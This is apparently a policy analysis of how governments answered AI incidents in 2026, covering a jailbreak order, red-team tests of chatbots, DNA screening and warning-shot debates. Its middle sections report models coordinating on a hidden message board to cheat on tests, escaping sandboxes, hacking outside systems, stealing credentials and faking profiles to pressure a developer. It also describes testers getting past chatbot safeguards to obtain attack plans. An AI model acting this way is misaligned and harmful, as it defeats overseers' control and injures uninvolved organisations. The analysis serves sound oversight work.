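Anthropic's promises to tell officials about jailbreaks and misuse fill part of the gap that American reporting laws leave for near misses. But they cover only one company, and the public cannot easily check whether it keeps them. Anthropic wanted strong regulation that applied equally to all leading developers.

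Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

1. how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
2. how many different harmful tasks it works for
3. how much effort an attacker needs to use it
4. how easily other people could find it

The June bypass scores low on the first point of this scale because weaker models could do the same work. Such a scale would have helped officials on 12 June, but the company at the centre of the dispute proposed it after the event, so the score it gives that event carries little weight. The scale's value will depend on whether governments and independent testers accept it for later cases.

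### Models that broke out of their tests

While officials were dealing with Fable, OpenAI had a more serious problem that its staff did not fully understand. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, OpenAI told a security conference in August that a group of models had set up a hidden message board during cybersecurity tests in May and June and exchanged ideas about how to cheat. The models eventually reached the internet. Staff noticed and cleaned up the compromised system, but the models escaped again two days later. OpenAI learned of the second escape only in July, when Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it.

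The models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. One agent then broke into an outside system because that system held information related to the benchmark the agent was trying to solve, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. OpenAI said that a research model it had never released, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. The company published its account on 21 July. A day earlier, it had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

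Anthropic's review of its own tests, which it published on 30 July, found six runs in which Claude had gained access to outside systems, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That is about one in 23,500 of the runs it examined. The six runs made up three incidents, and in all of them Claude used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it broke into the website of a real company with the same name.
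- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, believing it was part of a simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, from which Claude's code took login details.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after realising that what it had reached had nothing to do with the test.

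The configuration error behind all three came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Meta said Irregular had also wrongly given one of Meta's models internet access, and that model also broke into a real company. In a separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created false online profiles to press a software developer into approving malicious code, but the developer refused. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

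The known harm was unauthorised access and stolen login details. The successful intrusions were therefore small disasters, while the attempt on the software developer was a near miss. Security experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* blamed preventable mistakes in the test environments and saw no rebellion by the models. This fairly describes the Anthropic and Meta cases but is less convincing for OpenAI, whose models coordinated with each other and used a previously unknown flaw.

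Both explanations lead to similar remedies. Companies can run dangerous tests on computers with no outside connection and watch the tests closely. A model has to cross a physical connection whatever method it uses to escape, so disconnecting the computers would have prevented the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intrusions. It would also cost little compared with building the models. It would not have helped the British testers, who wanted the model online and needed some way to approve or stop its actions. Kok Tin Gan, a security executive quoted in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), made a similar point about deciding what AI agents may do and which actions need approval.

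### Letters and voluntary commitments

Anthropic suspended all cybersecurity tests that could reach the internet, and OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was writing new standards. Officials also responded quickly, but at first only with letters. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, demanded details from both companies. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted their chief executives to testify.

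The July incidents had features that usually help an event get lawmakers' attention. Several similar cases came to light within weeks, specific victims could be identified, and both parties were already worried about AI. Even so, a bill to make reviews of advanced models mandatory stalled in Congress.

The main American measure was a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

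An outside auditor could have prevented several of the July incidents by trying to reach the internet from inside a supposedly sealed environment. This would be like a covert test at an airport checkpoint, but much easier to run. Hiring an outsider is no guarantee, though, because Irregular was an outside specialist and its own environment was misconfigured. The accord will be well aimed only if the standards require auditors to test the environments as well as the paperwork. The accord covers more variants than the June order did, because it applies to several companies and does not depend on how a model escapes, but a company can leave it.

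Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that their tests were meant to stay in a laboratory, and the Commission could reply that the models attacked real systems. The EU's response cannot be scored on the hindsight test until that question is settled.

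### Requests that Anthropic blocked

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked requests related to pathogens. The same month it disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to use its model to build missiles, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Of all the incidents, these come closest to an AI misuse attempt foiled by an AI safeguard or the model's limits.

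Blocked attempts are also hard for an outsider to interpret, because a block does not show whether the user was serious. Building a missile takes materials, machinery and skilled people, so the attempt in Yemen may have failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the model. A company reporting on its own safeguards also has a reason to choose cases in which they worked.

No new rule is known to have followed from either disclosure. Like an arrest, a block looks like proof that the system works, and it produces no footage of a burning device and often no defendant. On the five tests, a block does well on hindsight and cost, as long as it refuses few legitimate researchers. It does less well on variants, because a refused user can ask another model. The select-agent rules would still restrict that user's ability to get a listed pathogen from a supplier.

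### GAO's tests of four chatbots

GAO had used fake companies to test the licensing of radioactive materials, and in April 2026 its investigators posed as attackers to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They tested each chatbot once, on a randomly assigned scenario that was either a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that all four produced feasible plans, with specific targets and times, in less than 12 hours.

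Every chatbot's safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts at some point, but the investigators got past them all with common techniques. GAO checked the plans by visiting sites and consulting experts, including the head of a city bomb squad, according to ABC News. Mascaro (2026) noted in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan put roads in the wrong places and another ignored high walls that would have hidden the target.

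Four successes in four attempts is a small sample, but if each test had the same chance of success, that chance was probably above 47%. One test per chatbot is too few to rank them, and GAO did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan. The investigators were also trained and patient, and they never had to obtain materials or build anything.

GAO acknowledged that the information was not new. The chatbots assembled it into a plan in hours, while a person might need weeks or months. This speedup is plausible, but measuring it would require comparing the investigators with equally skilled people who had no chatbot. Even if chatbots greatly shortened planning, that would matter most to someone who already had the materials.

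The companies did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful answers. Anthropic accepted the general point but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google replied, correctly, that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since April, but only new tests could show by how much.

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO for the study. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027 and said one of her first hearings would deal with AI risks. "We need to act now," she told reporters on 18 November.

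The government responded much faster in June. Amazon's researchers got Fable to do something that far weaker models could also do, and within three days of Fable's release the government had in effect taken it off the market. GAO obtained plans for mass murder from the four most used chatbots, and seven months later it published a report that led to a promise of hearings. Congress works slowly, whereas the Commerce Department had a legal power it could use the same day. The response seems to have depended less on the danger than on who received the evidence and what they could do with it.

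### How the responses stand in December 2026

| Incident | Response | Legal force | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, reported November 2025 | Anthropic closed the accounts; House committee called the company to testify | None | Brief |
| Plots with chatbots, 2025–26 | Arrests; House bill for yearly threat assessments | Bill had not become law | – |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | Bar on foreign nationals | Binding order | 18 days |
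| Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | New classifier; promises to the government | Voluntary | Since June 2026, no end date |
| Models that broke out of tests, disclosed July–August 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary | Since 29 September 2026 |
| Models that broke out of tests, disclosed July–August 2026 | Planned EU investigations | Binding law, disputed scope | Not yet open on 4 December |
| Blocked pathogen requests, September 2026 | Anthropic's own safeguards | None | – |
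| GAO's chatbot tests, November 2026 | Senate hearings | None | Planned for January 2027 |

The "passing mistake", a misdirected rule that does not last, is the only one of the four outcomes in the two-by-two table that has clearly occurred. The June order is an example. The accord and Anthropic's promises to share information could become standing safeguards, but they are only a few months old and nobody can enforce them. There has been no lapsed safeguard because there has not yet been a well-aimed binding rule.

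No law falls in the "entrenched mistake" cell, the one that worries people most. The new Fable classifier comes closest, because it stayed in place after the order that prompted it ended. A year is also a short time to wait for such a law, since airport shoe removal took nearly five years to become compulsory.

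## Which AI incidents would lead to well-aimed rules

The next AI incident may be of a kind that governments have not yet faced. The table gives forecasts for six kinds of foiled incident. The first percentage is the chance that one widely reported incident leads the country where it happens to adopt, within two years, a binding rule it would not otherwise have adopted. The second is the chance that such a rule would be well aimed. Both are rough judgements based on the older cases and could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

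| Incident | Likely first proposal | Likely misfire | Better-aimed measure | Binding rule | Well aimed, if it comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police stop a bomb plot planned with a chatbot | Duty on AI companies to report threats | Police receive masses of angry or morbid talk | Narrow duty, after human review | 10% | 35% |
| A company blocks help towards a pathogen | Wider refusals on biology | Researchers lose a useful tool | Screening of DNA orders | 10% | 75% |
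| An attacker uses an open model and fails | Ban on open models, or identity checks | Only the law-abiding are affected | Tests before publication; controls on materials | 15% | 20% |
| A utility stops an AI-run attack | Limits on the model involved | Weak passwords stay in place | Security standards for utilities | 25% | 50% |
| A company prevents a theft of model weights | Limits on foreign access | Insiders and weak networks remain | Security standards for weights | 20% | 65% |
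| An official test exposes weak safeguards | Hearings and demands for a fix | A patch for the tested requests | Repeated independent tests before release | 20% | 50% |

In every row, the most likely result is no binding rule. Combining the two percentages gives about a 12% chance of a misdirected rule for the open model and the utility, and a 2% or 3% chance for the blocked pathogen request. The 10% estimate for chatbot plots fits the record so far. If each of the eleven plots that ICCT counted had a 10% chance of leading to a rule, there would be a 31% chance that none did. All eleven also happened less than two years ago.

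### A bomb plot planned with a chatbot

Police who search a suspect's phone can learn about the chatbot without the company's help, so they decide whether to disclose its role. Most such cases fail at the next stage, attention, because an arrest looks like a success. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) describes an arrest that October, after Interpol flagged a man's conversations with Claude. Prosecutors warned of a "catastrophic" outcome if the court released him. His lawyer said there was "no weight behind" the words and called them a stress-induced outburst after his client had tried to use the chatbot to treat an ear infection. A company deciding whether to call the police would have the same doubt about whether a user was serious, with less information.

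Canada offers a preview of the first proposal, although the attack there was not foiled. OpenAI suspended a British Columbia user's account in June 2025 over disturbing conversations but did not tell the police, because it saw no evidence of an immediate risk of severe harm to others. In February 2026 the user, then 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*). In September, after a report on the chats, the province's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). Days later Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

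As Kingdon would expect in a crisis, the government already had a remedy at hand. It had introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June as the successor to an online-harms bill that never passed. The bill would keep children under 16 off social media, with exemptions, but the Tumbler Ridge attacker was at least 17 when OpenAI suspended her account. The chatbot provisions are more relevant to the case. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that operators would have to describe any protocols they have for alerting the police to serious risks and publish how often they use them. The new regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. In early December, Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill before a committee (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)).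 Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026) reported that the government was willing to change it.

Others want a firm duty to report. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* sets out the argument from the Tarasoff case, in which California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. On this argument, a company that knows of a threat is in a similar position. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes copying American child-protection law, under which online providers must report abuse material as soon as reasonably possible. But that material is illegal in itself, so reporting it doesn't require a company to predict what a user will do, as reporting a threat would.

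A broad duty to report users to the police would produce mostly false warnings. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot in a year, that 20 of them are planning an attack, and that software flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. If every flag were reported, the police would receive 18 real warnings among 100,000 false ones. If human reviewers first discarded 99% of the false alarms and, by mistake, half of the real ones, the police would receive nine real warnings among about 1,000, few enough to investigate. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern will be the same whenever attackers are rare and users are many.

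Heavy fines push companies towards reporting too much. Robert Diab, in The Walrus, took seriously the worry that companies would overreport ambiguous signals and that users would lose trust. An Epoch Times commentary, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, makes a similar argument about the bill's penalties, which can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. The privacy group EPIC (2026) has drafted a model law that would stop companies from giving police access to chats without a proper warrant. Without an exception for emergencies, such a law could block the most useful reports.

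Lior proposes a narrow duty to report conversations that software has flagged and people have reviewed, as in the OpenAI case. A wider duty might lead companies to stop monitoring conversations, since they can't report what they don't know about, though Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness as an excuse. Publishing the number of reports, as Canada has proposed, would help show whether a duty was working. The chance of a well-aimed rule is only 35%, because it is easier for a minister to announce a broad duty than to defend a threshold for reporting.

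### A blocked request about a pathogen

A blocked request becomes public only if the company discloses it. If lawmakers did learn of one, the obvious proposal would be to make every chatbot refuse more questions about biology. Those refusals would mostly hinder vaccine researchers, and a refused user could try another model.

Even with advice, an attacker needs biological material. Laboratories commonly order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, which can screen orders by comparing each one with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) says this practice grew through "a progression of reactive steps" after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. Companies responded to that demonstration with voluntary screening.

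On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy, which works as follows:

1. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
2. Suppliers check orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and confirm who the customer is.
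3. Suppliers and screening companies report suspicious orders to the authorities, and suppliers keep records for at least eight years.
4. NIST runs adversarial tests on suppliers and their software.

New desktop machines must also refuse any job that the software has not cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can immediately lose funding for up to five years. The policy included covert testing from the start, whereas airport screening added it gradually. An executive order, not a blocked request, prompted the policy, which the White House issued 15 months late.

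The policy's main weakness is its coverage, since private laboratories can still buy from anyone. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy leaves older machines in use and applies only in the United States. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do its part. A later president could also withdraw the policy, which calls for a review at least every four years.

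Two bills would extend screening to more of the market. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill, introduced on 31 August, as still in committee. Industry support is unusually strong. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of synthetic DNA companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The DNA companies have a commercial reason, since suppliers that screen now compete with others that skip the expense. AI companies may prefer a rule that applies to another industry. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, but expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their American customers.

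In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) say success would mean more than 80% of suppliers screening orders and customers by 2030, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to those that screen, about 72% of suppliers would catch a dangerous order. The group also wants careless suppliers to remain hard to identify, because an attacker who knew which they were would use one of them.

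The 75% in the table reflects how much of this work is already finished. Congress may pass a screening law even without a blocked request, but the 10% covers only a rule that such a request causes.

### A failed attack with an open model

Anyone can download a model whose weights a company has published and run it privately. If an attacker used such a model, no company would have a record of the conversation. Investigators would have to find the model on the attacker's computer, and they might not look for it.

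If they did find it, some legislators would want to ban open models, and others would support whatever bill was already under consideration. In 2026 that could be the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would require age checks before anyone talks to an AI companion. The Record reported that users might have to show identity documents, biometric data or financial details repeatedly, and that companies could face fines of up to $100,000 per violation. Civil-liberties groups expect companies to overreact by shutting minors out of ordinary tools.

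The bill is meant to protect children, and its identity checks would do little to stop attackers, who could avoid them by running a model on their own computers. Even for hosted chatbots, Europe's registers of chemical buyers are a discouraging precedent because they are seldom checked. An identity check helps only if someone uses the identity to make a decision, as a DNA supplier does when it asks whether a customer has a laboratory.

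Testing a model before its weights are released is better aimed than banning open weights, provided the testers also try to remove its safeguards, since users can alter a downloaded model. Controls on ingredients and DNA would still apply to someone with an unrestricted model. But a ban in one country would leave foreign models available, while that country's researchers would lose models they can inspect and run on confidential data. The 20% in the table is the lowest figure for aim because a ban is so much easier to propose than a useful measure.

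### A stopped attack on a utility

An attack on a power grid or waterworks would get attention even if it failed, as the Oldsmar attack did. The AI's role would probably dominate the coverage, so the first proposal might be to restrict the model, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 in June. Liability rules are another possibility. In November, Newsroom America summarized a White House task force's recommendations on liability for cyberattacks.

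Either could miss the failed step, which may be as simple as a weak password. A utility that separates its control equipment from its office network and replaces default passwords is harder to attack, whatever tools the attacker has. The pipeline directives already contain most of the text needed to require these measures.

The likely result depends on the type of utility. TSA regulated pipelines within weeks of the Colonial attack, but the EPA's checks on waterworks did not survive a court challenge. The 25% in the table is an average of a much higher chance for a pipeline and a lower one for a town's water supply.

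### A prevented theft of weights

A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the company's safeguards or monitoring, and nobody could take it back. A failed theft is therefore among the most useful warnings a government could receive. A company could easily hide one, because its customers would notice nothing and California requires a report of stolen weights only if someone has died or been injured. In July 2026 the trade publication PYMNTS described a federal proposal that would make developers disclose any unauthorised access to weights, even if nobody was hurt. A broader draft with its own reporting duties, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was also under discussion in Washington.

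If officials suspected a foreign state of trying to steal a model's weights, they would probably first propose rules based on nationality, such as limits on who may work with the weights. The Commerce Department already has the legal power to impose such limits. But a thief could be a citizen, or could get in through a supplier's careless configuration like the one behind Anthropic's test incidents. Security standards for weights would limit how many people and machines can copy the files, restrict how much data can leave the network, and require developers to pay outsiders to attempt a theft. California already makes the largest developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, and researchers at RAND proposed a scale of five security levels in 2024. The EU's code of practice for advanced models also asks companies to plan for thieves inside and outside the firm.

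A prevented theft involves a single failed step and a limited number of companies to regulate, most of which want to protect the files anyway. This supports the 65% estimate that a resulting rule would be well aimed. The estimate for any rule at all is only 20%, mostly because outsiders might never hear of the attempt.

### An official test that exposes weak safeguards

A tester's findings are certain to be disclosed, because publishing them is the tester's job. Creating urgency is harder, as GAO found with radioactive licences and may find again with chatbots. Senators will hold hearings, and companies will say they have fixed the problem.

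The response would be misdirected if it covered only the tested requests, as Fable's new classifier does. Repeated tests by outsiders, with new scenarios each time, would show whether a safeguard works more generally. Each test should also compare the model with weaker models, a comparison officials lacked in June, and with a person using a search engine.

The American government's early access to Anthropic's models is voluntary, and the September accord's auditors will look mainly at the companies' internal controls. Child safety law offers a closer model. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that California passed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit. Lawmakers could extend that procedure to cover chatbots' help with attacks,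 although an auditor who only read the company's documents would miss what GAO found by trying.

### Features that seem to decide the outcome

The better responses tend to share five features: investigators can identify one failed step, they have evidence of the failure, someone has already drafted a measure, the available legal instrument can regulate that step, and officials can later adjust the burden the measure imposes.

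| Response | One failed step | Evidence shared | Measure drafted | Instrument fits | Costs revisable | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen transfers, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Good |
| Lighter ban, 2004 | No | Yes | No | No | From 2006 | Poor |
| Body scanners, 2010 | No | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Slowly | Doubtful |
| Air-freight data, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good |
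| Pipeline directives, 2021–22 | Yes | Yes | Partly | After revision | Yearly | Good after revision |
| Fable 5 order, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Poor |

How well the instrument fits the problem is the best predictor of whether rules are well aimed. Having a measure ready is a less reliable predictor, as the body scanners showed. Whether the costs can be revised seems to affect how long a mistake lasts more than whether officials make one, as with the Fable order.

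This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The five features come from the same cases, and once the result is known, it is easy to judge that an instrument fitted. A fairer test would be to score the next incident on the day it becomes public and compare the score with the rule two years later.

### The argument over warning shots

People who work on AI risk have long disagreed about whether a limited, visible failure would make governments act sensibly. Many of them are thinking of AI escaping human control and of remedies as drastic as halting development.

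Those who expect good to come of such incidents argue that officials find it hard to justify strict rules against a danger nobody has seen, and that an incident gives them a demonstrated failure to respond to. They add that a clumsy partial failure may well come before a catastrophic one, because developers replace their models often and the models are strong at some tasks and weak at others. A good outcome depends mainly on preparation, with proposals drafted and ideally some commitments made before the incident. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has taken a related position, saying that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of imminent danger and enough detail to design rules that address it.

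Sceptics reply that an incident makes people more afraid without making them understand the problem. A good rule has to get many things right at once, and frightened legislators are more likely to break something that works. The strictest rules may fall on countries and companies that were already the most careful. Rushed rules could also turn researchers against safety work. A government might even conclude from an incident that AI is powerful enough to deserve more investment. On this view, an incident helps only if it comes long before dangerous systems do, or if sound ideas about the danger are already widespread.

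Others doubt that there would be much response. They expect early reports to be confused, rival explanations to spread, and the public to get used to each new step. If an AI-assisted attack started a pandemic, investigators might never discover AI's role. These skeptics think an event would prompt a substantial response only if it were sudden and surprising, turned people against AI development, and happened when a workable policy was ready. Some campaigners add that the public must already have some idea of what such an event would mean.

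The record so far best supports the last group, since nearly all the chatbot plots ended with an arrest. The optimists can cite the July test escapes, which had an obvious AI cause and came ten weeks before the voluntary White House accord. The June order supports the sceptics' view of how well rules are aimed, but not their view of how long rules last.

Optimists and sceptics disagree less than they seem to, because both think the rules that follow an incident depend on the ideas already in circulation. In practice they dispute which ideas those are, and the answer differs by subject. After an incident involving synthetic DNA, legislators could draw on detailed proposals that many companies support, but after one involving an open model, they would find few worked-out options between doing nothing and a ban.

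### Where the comparison with older fields breaks down

An AI company can change its product for every user at once. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police, according to arcanistzed's newsletter post *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. No law required the change. By contrast, changing what happens at airports took new procedures, machines and thousands of trained staff. Central control makes a lasting, misdirected law less likely, because a quick fix removes some of the pressure for one. But it makes misdirected company safeguards more likely, because a company can impose them overnight without a public comment period. The company can remove them just as fast, but outsiders may not know enough to ask it to.

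The speed of change in AI mostly makes rules harder to aim well. A rule that names a model or a level of ability can be out of date before it takes effect. Shoes did not change while the shoe rule was becoming compulsory, but weaker models could already do what alarmed officials in Fable. Evidence also goes out of date, as Google's reply to GAO about its earlier models showed. Rules about physical materials hold up better, because a more capable chatbot does not remove the need for DNA, but they still need revising. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences, and to review the rules every two years.

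The consequences of a late or badly aimed rule are harder to repair when models are open. Within hours of the liquid plot coming to light, governments could restrict what passengers carried onto aircraft. After an attack with an open model, governments have no comparable way to keep the next attacker from the same files, and a new rule can affect only later models. This strengthens the case for acting before publication, based on test results, because copies will already be out by the time an attack is foiled. It also makes a sweeping ban more tempting to legislators who have just learned that they cannot recall released models.
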